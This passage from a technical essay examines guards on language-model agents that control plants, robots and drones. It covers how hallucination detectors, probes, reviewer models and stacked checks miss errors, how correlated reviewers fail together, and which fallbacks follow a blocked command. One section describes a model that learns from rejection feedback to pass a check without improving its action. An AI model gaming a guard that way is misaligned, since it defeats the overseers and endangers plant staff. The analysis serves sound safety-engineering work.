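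Five samples can agree by chance. If a model gives a leak as the cause in only 60% of its answers, all five samples will still name a leak about 8% of the time, and the entropy calculated from them will be zero.

The grouping step can also go wrong. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, some answers gave a launch date as 1 October 1998 and others gave only the year. Because the year doesn't imply the full date, the method put them in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer. A plant guard would likewise separate "352 K" from "about 350 K" unless an engineer set a tolerance.

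Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 over 30 combinations of models and question sets, compared with 0.69 for entropy computed from wording alone. Those models are now old, and later results are weaker. In the *OpenHalDet* tests, with five samples per question, Li and colleagues measured 0.60 and 0.63 for semantic entropy on tool calls by the two Llama models. The datasets and sample counts differ between the two studies, so the drop doesn't isolate the effect of newer models. In the same *OpenHalDet* tests, a score based on the probabilities the model gave its own words in a single answer reached 0.83 and 0.66 and took much less computation. These results suggest testing that score first when the model's software provides word probabilities.

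### When every sample is wrong

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect *confabulations*, their term for answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that an irrelevant change such as a new random seed can alter them. They state that the method doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong. If five samples all repeated GPT-5 nano's mistake with the leaking drum, their semantic entropy would be zero.

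In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on wrong answers that the model repeated in all 15 extra samples for a question. Semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.36 and 0.54 on these errors, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between samples. The low scores follow almost directly from how the researchers selected the errors, because an answer that never varies has no entropy to measure.

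Across nine Qwen and Llama models, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many repeated errors, or slightly more. Repeated errors therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' mistakes, so sampling may become less useful as models improve.

An invented statement can also make later ones look more certain. Suppose the model invents a bottom temperature of 347 K and then writes that the steam valve must be sticking. The second claim follows reasonably from the first, so samples that share the invented reading may well agree on it. Chakrabarti (2026) measured this effect in four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters in *Reliability Scales Inversely*. Semantic entropy was 28 to 34% lower on fabrications that directly followed another fabrication than on the first in a run. The later fabrications were also more common (10,900, compared with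 2,858 first fabrications).

Chakrabarti argues that the model treats its own earlier words as given. Its uncertainty rises at the first invented detail and falls by half within one token, although a stronger model still assigns quite different probabilities to the words that follow. A detector that uses only the first model's uncertainty can't measure that disagreement.

The paper's title overstates the problem, since the larger Qwen3 models generally made fewer unsupported claims. But the 8-billion-parameter model was 1.71 times as likely to make an unsupported claim after another unsupported claim as after a supported one. For the smallest model, the ratio was 1.08. A guard could reduce this effect by asking about each claim in a separate prompt that leaves out the model's earlier text.

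A fresh prompt won't help if the plant data in it are wrong, because every sample then starts from the same false reading.

### Classifiers that mark unsupported words

A *word classifier* compares an answer with a trusted text and marks the parts that the text doesn't support. One example is HaluGate, from vLLM, an open-source project for running language models. HaluGate uses the output of the agent's tools as the trusted text and works in two stages.

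The first stage is a small classifier that takes about 12 milliseconds to predict from the user's request whether the answer will need fact-checking. A request for a poem, for example, skips the second stage.

In the second stage, another small model receives the tool output, the question and the answer, and labels each token of the answer as supported or unsupported. HaluGate joins neighbouring unsupported tokens into phrases. A third model compares each phrase with the tool output and sorts it into one of three classes:

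- If the tool output contradicts the phrase, HaluGate gives it a severity of 4.
- If the tool output neither supports nor contradicts it, the severity is 2.
- If the tool output supports it after all, HaluGate removes the flag.

If a tool returns 352 K and the model writes "the bottom temperature has dropped to 347 K", the number should get a severity of 4. A direct lookup detects this mismatch more reliably than the classifier does. The classifier is more useful for a phrase such as "the level has been steady all morning", which has no single number to look up.

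According to vLLM, the whole process usually takes 76 milliseconds and rarely more than 162. The time grows with the length of the tool output, and the developers report about 365 milliseconds for 16,000 tokens. They estimate that a review by GPT-4 takes 2 to 5 seconds.

By vLLM's own account, HaluGate's token labels alone miss nearly half of the hallucinations, and a third of their flags are false. The comparison step can remove false flags but can't add phrases that the labels missed, so the complete system misses at least as many hallucinations. vLLM gives no accuracy figure for the two steps together.

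The first stage, a classifier that decides which requests need fact-checking, may skip plant instructions that should be checked. Its training examples of requests that need no fact-checking include creative writing, programming and opinions. An instruction such as "bring the column back to normal" isn't a factual question, so the classifier may treat it the same way, even though the resulting proposal depends on several readings.

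HaluGate also needs tool output to compare against, and it labels the answer as unverified if there is none. Its example configuration only attaches a warning to the response, which would do nothing on a plant unless the write path acted on it.

### Probes inside the model

While a language model generates text, it computes a long list of numbers for each token. A *probe* is a small classifier that learns to recognise fabrication from those numbers. The simplest kind computes

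p = σ(w·h + b)

where *h* is the list for one token, *w* and *b* are weights learned from labelled examples, and σ converts the result to a probability between 0 and 1. The model has already computed *h*, so the probe adds almost no time and can raise a flag before the sentence is complete.

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to detect invented names, dates and citations. On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, their best probe had an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy. At a setting that wrongly flagged 10% of genuine items, the probe caught 72% of the invented ones, while semantic entropy caught 39%.

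The researchers say this is not good enough for high-stakes use. When they made the model stop answering at a high probe score, it lost about half of its correct answers in exchange for a meaningful cut in hallucinations. The training labels, which came from a language model with web search, were also imperfect. On text with planted errors, that model found 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged items.

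These probes may also miss a false relation between real things. "P-201A feeds the reactor" is false because P-201A returns liquid to the column, but the pump and the reactor both exist, so there is no invented name to detect.

Two probes, SAPLMA and MIND, did well on tool calls in the *OpenHalDet* tests, scoring between 0.86 and 0.93 on all four models. A third, ICR Probe, scored only 0.50 to 0.71. The probes had an advantage because Li and colleagues trained and tested them on different parts of the same dataset. Tan and colleagues found that probes usually did worse when the training and test questions came from different datasets. A plant would therefore need its own labelled examples, and few plants are likely to have many recorded fabrications.

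An outside customer can't read a closed model's internal activations, but may be able to run its text through an open model and probe that model instead. When Obeso and colleagues tried this with five open models, the AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of that of a probe on the model that wrote the text. This method requires an extra pass through the second model.

A second model can also supply information that the first lacks. When Tan and colleagues combined probes on two models, the AUROC for detecting repeated errors in Llama 3.1 8B's answers to science questions rose from 0.79 to 0.87. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5 14B consistently got wrong.

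### Review by a second model

A guard can also use a second model to check whether a proposal is sound. The second model receives the proposal and its context and returns a verdict, a rating or a written objection. This method needs no training data or access to internal numbers, and it can cover relations and reasoning that a word classifier would miss. It requires at least one more model call, which takes seconds or longer with a large model.

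Review works best if the two models make different mistakes. The figure from Tan and colleagues is encouraging on this point, but other studies are less encouraging. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between models that share a developer or underlying architecture, and between accurate models, whoever made them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

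Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested recent models from three companies. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the better of two answers in 400 pairs. They were right 91 to 93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56. The researchers convert such a correlation into an equivalent number of independent reviewers,

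n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)·ρ)

where *n* is the number of reviewers and ρ the average correlation. Three reviewers with ρ = 0.56 carry about as much independent information as 1.4. A larger group of ten reviewers, built from five small open models with two prompts each, had a correlation of 0.21 and was worth about 3.5.

Choosing reviewers from different companies made almost no difference. The average correlation between leading models was 0.42 across companies and 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. A majority vote of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 was right on 68% of a second set of 300 pairs, slightly below the three models' average of 71%.

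The type of question may explain much of the difference from Tan and colleagues' result. They used open questions, which have many possible wrong answers, and counted only errors that both models repeated consistently. When a question has only two possible answers, any two models that are both wrong must give the same answer. The same applies to reviewers that can only pass or block a proposal.

Mixing strong and weak models reduces the overlap in their errors. The leading models' errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of the small open models. But the small models were wrong more often, and a mixed group of 11 reviewers scored 91.5% on the first set, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone.

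Scoring outputs with other software instead of a language model may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested two *decision models*, which grade text against written criteria and are faster and cheaper than language models. Language models also made nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. The data don't show whether shared training, overly literal reading or disagreement among the human graders caused this overlap.

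Giving the reviewing model a reading from a second instrument may help more than choosing a model from a different company, because the same faulty reading can lead both models to approve the proposal.

### Robot motions that can't be carried out

Vision-language-action models output robot motions directly, often as lists of joint speeds or positions. A motion can be impossible even though it isn't true or false.

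In *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models*, Soh and Lim define an *action hallucination* as an action that would break a physical or environmental constraint if the robot carried it out from its true state. Moving an arm through a table or beyond a joint's limit would count. Their validity test, f(s, a), equals 1 if action *a* is valid in state *s* and 0 if it isn't. Many vision-language-action models turn random numbers *z* into a motion, so the hallucination rate in a state is the probability, over all random inputs, that f is 0.

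A *plan hallucination* is a sequence of actions that contains an invalid action or fails to reach the goal. For example, a plan that leads a robot to safely put a cup on the wrong shelf is a hallucination, even if every action in it is valid.

Soh and Lim argue that the design of these models makes some invalid actions unavoidable. Suppose a robot can pass a kitchen island on the left or the right. The model is *continuous*, meaning that a small change in *z* causes only a small change in the motion. If some values of *z* send the robot left and others send it right, some values in between must send it into the island.

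A simple example shows how often this could happen. Let *z* be a number drawn from a standard bell curve, and suppose the robot's sideways shift is 2·z metres when *z* is near zero. If the island blocks every shift smaller than 0.5 m, then any *z* between −0.25 and 0.25 causes a collision, which is about 20% of the time. A model that switches more sharply, with a shift of 10·z metres, would collide about 4% of the time. The rate falls as the switch gets sharper, but it never reaches zero while the model remains continuous and uses both routes.

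More training data can't remove this problem. The model can drop one of the routes, which makes it less flexible, or a separate step can choose left or right before the model generates the motion. Soh and Lim recommend the second option, although that step can choose the wrong route.

Tasks that need precision pose a different difficulty. When a robot inserts a peg into a hole, only a very thin band of possible motions is valid, and a model that spreads its output smoothly will mostly miss it. Refining the motion over many small steps helps but slows the controller.

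Errors compound over long tasks. If each step has at most a 99% chance of making valid progress, a 100-step task succeeds at most 37% of the time.

These arguments assume the model knows the robot's state perfectly, so errors in vision would add to the errors they describe. They don't show how often any particular robot produces invalid motions. The argument about the island also doesn't apply to models that choose between routes in a separate, discrete step.

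A text detector can't find these errors because there is no sentence to compare with a record. Even if the model also writes "going around the island", that text can accurately describe a motion that hits the island. Agreement between samples can also be misleading. If half of the sampled motions go left and half go right, grouping them by route gives an entropy of 0.69, although every motion may be valid. If they all take the same route through a pallet that the camera missed, the entropy is zero. The guard has to test the motion itself against joint limits, obstacles and stopping distance.

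### What a score can justify

A high score is a good reason to check an output more closely. If five explanations of the falling drum level split into groups of two, two and one, the guard could request another level reading, require a rollout or send the case to an operator. These responses suit an unreliable detector because a false alarm delays a sound proposal without immediately rejecting it. There may be little time for them, though, as with the failed reflux pump. Turning the score into a fixed rule also requires a threshold, which depends on how harmful false alarms and missed fabrications are.

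A command needs the same limit checks and rollout whatever score the model's explanation gets. A low score may mean that the explanation is correct, or that the model repeats the same mistake every time. Even a correct explanation can accompany a dangerous command.

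## What happens after a block

A block stops a bad command from reaching the machine, but it doesn't repair the fault that prompted the command. If the column's reflux pump has failed and the guard rejects the model's plan, the column still has no reflux. The system therefore needs a *fallback*, a rule for what to do when it accepts no proposal.

| Response | On the column | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
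| Ask again | Send the model the reason for the rejection and request a new plan | Each attempt takes time and gives the guard another chance to err |
| Substitute | Cut the feed instead of raising the steam | The substitute may not suit this fault |
| Hold | Leave every setpoint where it is | The fault continues |
| Stop | Shut off feed and steam | Production ends and the plant has to restart |
| Switch to a backup | Give control to a simple, tested controller | The backup can recover only from some states |
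| Call a person | Show an operator the plant state and the rejected plan | Help may come too late |

Engineers can combine these, for example by holding while the model tries again and calling an operator at the same time.

### Holding and stopping

When the system holds, the ordinary controllers keep working towards their last targets. Vyas and Mercangöz in effect tested this response on their simulated reactor and column by running every fault scenario without an agent and leaving the faults in place. The table lists the ten scenarios with a single fault.

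| Fault | Time from fault to plant stop |
|---|---|
| Reflux pump fails | 6.9 min |
| Top-product pump fails | 12.4 min |
| Condenser loses most of its cooling | 13.2 min |
| Drum below the condenser leaks | 36.2 min |
| Bottom-product pump fails | 38.7 min |
| Feed pump fails | 71.1 min |
| Hydrogen vent loses capacity | 167.8 min |
| Reactor pressure sensor reads low | 187.5 min |
| Reactor outlet loses capacity | No stop |
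| Reactor heater sticks at full output | No stop |

Holding is acceptable for the stuck heater because the reactor warms up only until an interlock at 348 K starts emergency cooling, and the plant keeps running. But holding is harmful when the reflux pump fails. The pump normally returns liquid to the top of the column, and without it the lowest tray runs short of liquid within seven minutes. A working standby pump is available, but it starts only on command, so the plant stops if a guard blocks that command and holds.

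Whether stopping is possible or safe also depends on the machine. A warehouse robot can usually stop and wait, but the simulated car in the ReGuard tests had no brakes, and a hovering drone falls if its motors stop. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026) describes real drones flown by a language model, with a radio kill switch that works independently of the model and its server. The switch is a sensible last resort when a drone is out of control, but after a rejected waypoint, hovering would be better while the battery lasts.

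### Asking again

Retries need a limit. *PEACE* (2026) describes a drone agent that plans a whole mission in one model call. An invalid plan either ends the mission or triggers a limited number of new plans. The *OperAItor* tests allowed four proposals per decision.

Suppose that a guard passes 5% of bad proposals and that the model makes nothing but bad proposals for the present fault. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* proposals gets through is

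1 − (1 − 0.05)ⁿ

If a guard misses 5% of unsafe proposals and its misses are independent, the chance that at least one of four unsafe proposals reaches the plant is about 18.5%, almost four times the risk from a single proposal.

Retries are more attractive when the model is often right. Suppose half of its proposals are sound, and the guard passes 90% of those and 5% of the rest. A single attempt leads to a sound action 45% of the time and a bad one 2.5% of the time. Allowing up to four attempts raises these figures to about 88% and 4.9%. The retries nearly double the chance of a sound action, while the share of executed actions that are bad stays at roughly one in 19. Retries do the most harm when no sound proposal exists, because each extra attempt can then only add risk.

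Repeated attempts are rarely independent. If the model resubmits a blocked command and the guard applies fixed rules to the same state, the guard will block it again. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* includes a test in which models had to find a route from a fault state to normal operation on a map of permitted transitions. On each of the two largest map sizes, a small Llama model found a valid route on 5 of 20 maps at the first attempt, and up to five more attempts raised the total to only 6. If each attempt had an independent 25% chance of success, it would have solved about 16. The model was prompted to avoid routes it had already tried, but it mostly proposed them again. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini solved every map.

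### Feedback that mends and feedback that coaches

Later attempts can also become more likely to pass, because the model learns from the rejection reason what the guard checks for. Sometimes the new proposal is also better. During one of the drone flights, software rejected a command that would have crossed a *geofence*, a boundary around the permitted airspace, and Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered in one turn. This was a single unscripted event, but the check was a good one to learn from because a command can pass it only by keeping the drone inside the boundary.

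A model can more easily pass a check on a request's documentation without choosing a better action. Suppose the model asks to vent the reactor and the guard rejects the request because it cites no pressure reading. The model adds the current reading, a normal 3.0 bar. If the guard checks only that a reading is included, the request now passes, although venting is still unnecessary.

Comparing the commands before and after feedback helps separate the two cases. An unchanged command is fine if the rejection concerned a mistyped pump tag, but it should fail again if the rejection concerned the action itself, even with a better justification. The guard should also repeat every check on the new proposal, because a change that fixes one problem can create another.

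Vyas and colleagues measured how often feedback led to an accepted proposal. One of their tests used a simulated reactor whose cooling valve had stuck nearly closed, with ten runs per model and at most five rounds of feedback. The guard accepted a proposal only if a simulation predicted recovery. GPT-4.1 mini found acceptable setpoints in all ten runs, after about two rounds on average. GPT-4o mini succeeded immediately in four runs and failed in the other six.

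On a simulated mixing unit, GPT-4o mini corrected every rejected run when the fault was a leak, a clog or a failed pump. It corrected only 44% when a pump had weakened and 33% when a sensor was faulty. With the weakened pump, it chose all the equipment it needed but also kept switching on the main pump, and 71 of its 184 activations were unnecessary. Vyas and colleagues conclude that feedback can fix occasional slips but not a model's systematic mistakes about a fault.

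The plant also changes while the model revises its answer. On the real laboratory heaters in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, decisions took 34 seconds on average, compared with 12 on a simulation that paused for the model. The real heaters kept running on the previous command, so the readings no longer matched the model's predictions, which led to more retries. A guard should therefore take new readings before each attempt and check the final proposal against the latest ones.

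The limit on retries protects the plant only if the fallback is sound. That paper's design hands control to a conservative policy or a person when the attempts run out. In the heater tests, however, the software instead applied the best action available, even if that action had failed its checks.

### Substitutes and backup controllers

A substitute action can be better than holding or trying again. In the leaking-drum scenario, the *OperAItor* guard that uses a digital twin chose a plan that cut the feed and raised the temperature setpoint at the top of the column. The column then needed less reflux, and the drum kept enough liquid until the leak ended. The model had proposed this plan, and the guard's role was to compare the plan's predicted effect with that of doing nothing.

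The *Simplex* architecture prepares the substitute in advance. Lui Sha described it in a 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, which Crenshaw (2008) summarises as switching between a high-assurance and a high-performance controller. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), its original purpose was to let engineers test and update complex controllers on safety-critical machines. It has three parts:

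- a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe,
- a simple controller that engineers trust to handle dangerous situations, and
- a monitor that decides which of them has control.

The monitor must switch to the simple controller while that controller can still recover. For Or's warehouse robot, the simple controller could just brake, which takes 0.95 m of clear floor at 1.2 m/s, so the monitor has to switch before the clear distance falls below that. If the simple controller brakes only half as hard, it needs 1.40 m. The monitor must then take control from the model 0.45 m sooner, which causes false blocks when the model's plan was sound.

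*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) addresses this limit for mobile robots. A *region of attraction* is the set of states from which a controller can bring the machine back to where it should be. The system has several trusted controllers, works out their safe regions for the current conditions, and switches between them during recovery, which gives the unverified controller more freedom to act. In tests with injected faults, the system stayed safe while supervising a controller trained by imitation. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes another approach, Neural Simplex, in which the safe controller passes some information to the complex one so that it causes fewer unnecessary switches.

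Engineers have used this design for flight control and spacecraft, as *GURU* (2026) recounts. It suits language models because the monitor doesn't depend on how the controller works. Misra and colleagues point to a version called Black-Box Simplex for controllers whose internal workings are unavailable, as is usual with closed models. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes Simplex as the runtime layer for machines that use foundation models. Testing would set the monitor's thresholds, and verification would supply its limits. The paper is a research agenda and does not show that the combination works.

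In *SAGE-LLM* (2026), a drone system for pursuit and evasion, a formal check classifies each plan as safe or hazardous. If a plan is hazardous, a language model takes over to avoid the obstacle. The least predictable part of the system therefore handles the emergencies, and a false position reading could cause errors in both the planner and its backup. A braking program that uses its own distance sensor would be easier to trust.

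Returning to ordinary control is a useful backup on a process plant only if ordinary control can handle the fault. The simulated column's controllers were running in the scenarios without an agent, and most of those scenarios still ended in a plant stop. A useful backup would need at least a rule that starts the standby pump when a pump fails.

### Calling a person

Some faults need a response that the agent has no command for. For example, no single permitted action worked in any of the four scenarios where the condenser lost cooling. The permitted actions included standby pumps, feed changes, venting, emergency cooling and new temperature setpoints at the top and bottom of the column. An operator might restore the cooling supply or shut the plant down in an orderly way, but has only 13.2 minutes to respond when this is the only fault.

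The monitoring software in *OperAItor* estimates the time to a limit as

τ = |L − x| / |ẋ|

where *x* is the current value, *L* the limit and ẋ the rate at which *x* is approaching the limit. If the column pressure is 1.20 bar, the limit is 1.35 bar and the pressure is rising by 0.01 bar a minute, the estimate is 15 minutes. Suppose an operator needs ten minutes to respond and each model attempt takes two. A system that calls the operator only after four failed attempts has used eight minutes and will get help three minutes too late. It should call first and let the model keep trying. The formula assumes a constant rate, and Vyas and Mercangöz describe it as a rough indicator, not a validated prediction of the trip time.

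Lack of authority can also require a call to the operator, as in one of Misra and colleagues' distillation cases. The call should include the fault, the rejected actions and the time left, so that the operator doesn't have to repeat the diagnosis. Each call takes the operator's attention from other work, which limits how often a guard can make one.

### The *OperAItor* comparison

Vyas and Mercangöz tested five guards with four language models in 20 fault scenarios, half with one fault and half with two or three. The first fault began at ten minutes. In scenarios where the plant would stop without intervention, the faults lasted until at least ten minutes after it would have stopped, and the simulation then continued for at least another hour. An agent therefore had to keep the plant running until the faults ended and avoid leaving it in a state that would stop it later.

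One of the five guards was the executability check alone. The other four followed that check with a second call to the same model as reviewer, the recovery-seeking digital twin, ADMIT's gates T0 to T3, or ADMIT's gates T0 to T4.

If no proposal passed, the reviewer and both ADMIT guards sent no new command. The twin could still send the best rejected plan if it improved on doing nothing, and it then scheduled another decision for ten minutes later.

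The tests also used two decision schedules. In the first, GPT-5 nano could act every five minutes while a fault remained. In the second, which all four models used, the agent made one decision per fault episode and another only after a new top-priority alarm or pump failure. Together, the schedules made up 500 runs. The table shows how many of the 20 scenarios ended in a plant stop. Without an agent, 18 did.

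| Model and schedule | Executability only | Reviewer | Digital twin | T0 to T3 | T0 to T4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 nano, event-driven | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B, event-driven | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B, event-driven | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, event-driven | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

On the event-driven schedule, GPT-5 nano, Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B had seven stops with only the executability check, and between five and eight with an additional guard. Most of the improvement from 18 stops therefore came from having an agent that acted, since the additional guard changed the count by at most two. Guards mattered more when GPT-5 nano could intervene repeatedly, because it had more opportunities to upset the plant. In that case, the twin and the T0 to T3 gates cut its stops from nine to five.

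The type of fault explains much of this pattern. Of the 18 scenarios that stopped the unaided plant, eight involved a failed pump, from which an agent could largely recover by starting the standby. Three involved slow faults in the reactor's vent or pressure sensor. In the other seven, which involved lost condenser cooling or a leaking drum, most combinations of model and guard failed. An ordinary automatic rule could also start a standby pump, but the study didn't compare the agents with one, so the results don't show how much a language model adds to good conventional automation.

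Llama 3.2 3B improved the most, from 13 stops to seven with T0 to T3. Blocking bad actions may have contributed little to this. In the four scenarios where a single pump failed, Llama took no action with only the executability check, but it started the standby within 2.5 minutes with the ADMIT gates. Vyas and Mercangöz suggest that the structured form and the feedback steered the small model towards a usable command. The ADMIT configurations also used a language model for planning, and the others may not have, so the improvement can't be attributed to the gates alone. Review by a second call to Llama increased the number of stops to 15.

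The twin rejected most plans because its rollout predicted a plant stop or an incomplete recovery. ADMIT more often rejected a plan because of faults in its record. A stricter record therefore helped guide Llama in some cases, but it may have prevented Qwen3 8B from recovering in another, since that model's stops rose from seven to eight.

The researchers also calculated savings, using an illustrative charge of $20,000 per stop and assumed prices for materials and energy. The best event-driven result, GPT-5 nano with T0 to T3, saved $265,000 compared with no agent. Llama with the reviewer saved $70,000. The savings mostly reflect the number of stops, because charges for 18 stops account for $360,000 of the $399,000 difference between the plant with no agent and a plant without faults.

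### What could change the results

Vyas and Mercangöz ran each combination of model, guard and scenario only once, so they could not measure how much the results vary between runs, even for the larger differences. A difference of one or two stops could disappear in a second set of runs. The two guards that used the twin also had better predictions than would be possible at a real plant, because the twin matched the simulated plant exactly. A stop in the simulation can also mean the solver failed, although the researchers recorded those cases separately.

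Pausing the clock during each decision may matter just as much. With the two guards that used simulation, Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B took between 336 and 405 seconds per decision, so on a running plant they might have started the standby reflux pump too late. Money was a much smaller constraint. With GPT-5 nano, the T0 to T4 guard used almost nine times as many tokens as the executability check, but all 100 event-driven runs cost a total of $1.58 in API charges.

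The benchmark also can't properly credit an agent for calling a person, because the agent's command list has no such command and an orderly shutdown would count the same as any other plant stop. When condenser cooling is lost, an agent that correctly recognised its limits would score no better than one that did nothing.

### Why acceptance rates could not rank the guards

With repeated decisions, the digital twin, which tested proposals for full recovery, accepted GPT-5 nano's first proposal only 3% of the time. The executability-only configuration sent the first proposal that the interface could carry out. The twin had five plant stops and the executability check had nine, although the twin would have ranked far behind on acceptance rate.

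Ranking the guards by how many proposals they reject would be no better, because adding a reason to reject can increase the number of stops, as it did with Llama's reviewer. Two guards could each accept five of ten proposals, even if one accepted the five sound ones and the other accepted the five bad ones.

Retries distort the acceptance rate further. If a guard rejects three bad plans and accepts a sound fourth, its acceptance rate is 25%, even though the system took the right action in the end. The effect of a rejection also depends on the fallback. After rejecting four plans, the twin could still send one of them, while ADMIT would send nothing. Comparing the guards therefore requires tracing each fault to the action that reached the plant and what happened there.

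## How errors add up across several checks

Most practical guards combine several checks, and a proposal reaches the machine only if it passes all of them. A bad proposal gets through only if every check misses it, but any one check can block a sound proposal by mistake. For a fixed set of proposals, adding a check can therefore only lower the miss rate and raise the false-block rate, or leave them as they are.

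### The arithmetic of checks in series

Suppose each check misses a share *m* of bad proposals and wrongly blocks a share *f* of sound ones. If the checks err independently, the stack as a whole has

miss rate = Π m

false-block rate = 1 − Π(1 − f)

where Π means multiplying the values for all the checks. Two checks that each miss 10% of bad proposals together miss 1%. If each also blocks 5% of sound proposals, together they block 9.75%, and five such checks would block 22.6%.

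Two checks are independent if a miss by one doesn't change the probability that the other will miss the same proposal. If both checks miss exactly the same 10%, the joint miss rate stays at 10% and the second check adds nothing. Each check could have the same 10% miss rate if they were independent, so their separate rates can't show whether their misses overlap.

Medical and veterinary researchers have the same problem when they combine diagnostic tests. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a bowel disease in sheep, gives formulas that allow for overlap. For two checks, they become

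miss rate = m₁·m₂ + c_bad

false-block rate = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) − c_sound

where each *c* is a covariance, a number that is positive when the checks tend to err on the same cases. Overlap raises the miss rate but lowers the false-block rate. If both checks miss 10% and c_bad is 0.04, the joint miss rate is 5%. The second check then misses half of the bad proposals that the first one passed, although it misses only 10% overall. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* describes the same loss of sensitivity for positively dependent tests.

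### How much real checks overlap

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured the overlap between checks on software agents. The tests used 1,119 written actions (560 of them bad), such as shell commands and changes to cloud services. One check was a set of 174 rules that match text patterns, and the others were language models acting as judges.

| Pair of checks | Miss rate of each | Joint rate if independent | Measured joint rate |
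|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and Claude Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |
| Claude Haiku and Claude Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |

This supports combining different kinds of check, but it doesn't prove that rules and judges are independent. Their misses overlapped considerably more on another team's set of risky code snippets, most of which every check missed. A check can also be independent and still miss many bad actions. The rules missed 53% of bad actions on one collection of mostly cloud and infrastructure commands. None of the actions controlled physical equipment.

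Some errors overlap simply because certain cases are hard. Suppose one bad proposal in ten is hard, and two checks each miss 2% of the easy ones and 82% of the hard ones. Each check misses 10% overall. Even if their errors are independent within each group, both checks miss the same 6.8% of bad proposals, nearly all of them hard. Yang estimates that difficulty explains between 32% and 62% of the judges' excess joint misses, depending on the method.

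### One sensor, one model family, one specification

Several alarms can depend on a single sensor. The Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, a report by British regulators, explains how a petrol tank overflowed at a fuel depot in December 2005. The tank's level gauge stuck during filling. Three alarms set at different levels all relied on that gauge, so none went off. A separate switch should then have closed the inlet valves, but it did not work because the installers had left off a padlock that held its lever in the working position. They thought the padlock was only there to prevent tampering. Vapour from the spilled petrol exploded and injured more than 40 people.

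With the gauge stuck, the three alarms gave no more protection than one. The switch did not depend on the gauge, but it still needed correct installation and maintenance.

Even a rare cause of error can account for most of the bad proposals that several checks all miss, if the checks share it. Suppose 2% of bad proposals rest on a false reading that every check accepts, and each check independently misses 8.2% of the rest. Each check then misses about 10% overall, two checks both miss 2.7%, and three all miss 2.05%. Adding more checks that accept the same false readings cannot bring the rate below 2%. Sakharov (2026) warns of such common causes in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, which concerns the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, and recommends using different sensors, signal paths and power sources.

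Language-model reviewers have a similar ceiling. Hossain and colleagues use a formula to calculate how many independent reviewers a group is equivalent to. As the group grows, that number approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the average correlation between reviewers. With their average correlation of 0.56, even a very large group would be equivalent to no more than about 1.8 independent reviewers. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a similar correlation, 0.59, when small models made rough numerical estimates. Thirty answers from different models were equivalent to 1.65 independent answers, and models from the same family were not clearly more alike than others.

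*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared pairs from a set of 349 models and found that when both models were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time. A shared architecture added about 8 percentage points, and a shared company about 7. Choosing a reviewer model from another family may therefore remove some of the shared errors, but probably not most of them.

A majority vote of several models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority often outvoted the models that were right. A guard that lets any model block a proposal would avoid this, but it would also block every acceptable proposal that any model wrongly rejected.

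A faulty specification can defeat several checks even if they share no software. If an engineer enters the column's upper limit as 375 K instead of 365 K, a range check and a rollout that both use this limit may pass a setpoint of 370 K. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) calls the difference between meeting a specification and being safe the central open gap in checking robot plans. Sakharov describes a 2008 electrical fault at the collider that released several tonnes of helium into the tunnel. The flow was far above the worst case in an earlier risk analysis, so any protection sized from that analysis would have been too small.

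### CT-SAFR, a guard with four layers

*CT-SAFR* (Temel, 2026) reports unusually detailed figures for a stack of checks on a simulated warehouse robot. The robot's planner, Mistral-7B, writes out its reasoning before proposing an action. Temel has applied for a patent on the design.

| Layer | What it does | Detection in its own category | False positives | Share of issues | Latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
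| 1. Structure | Looks for circular reasoning, unsupported steps and bad formatting | 98.7% | 1.2% | 15% | 12 ms |
| 2. Physics | Tests distance to people, payload, collisions and joint limits | 99.8% | 0.3% | 28% | 45 ms |
| 3. Meaning | Compares claims with records and takes a vote | 94.2% | 3.1% | 42% | 380 ms |
| 4. Operator display | Shows a person the reasoning and any warnings | 94.0% | Not given | 15% | 25 ms |
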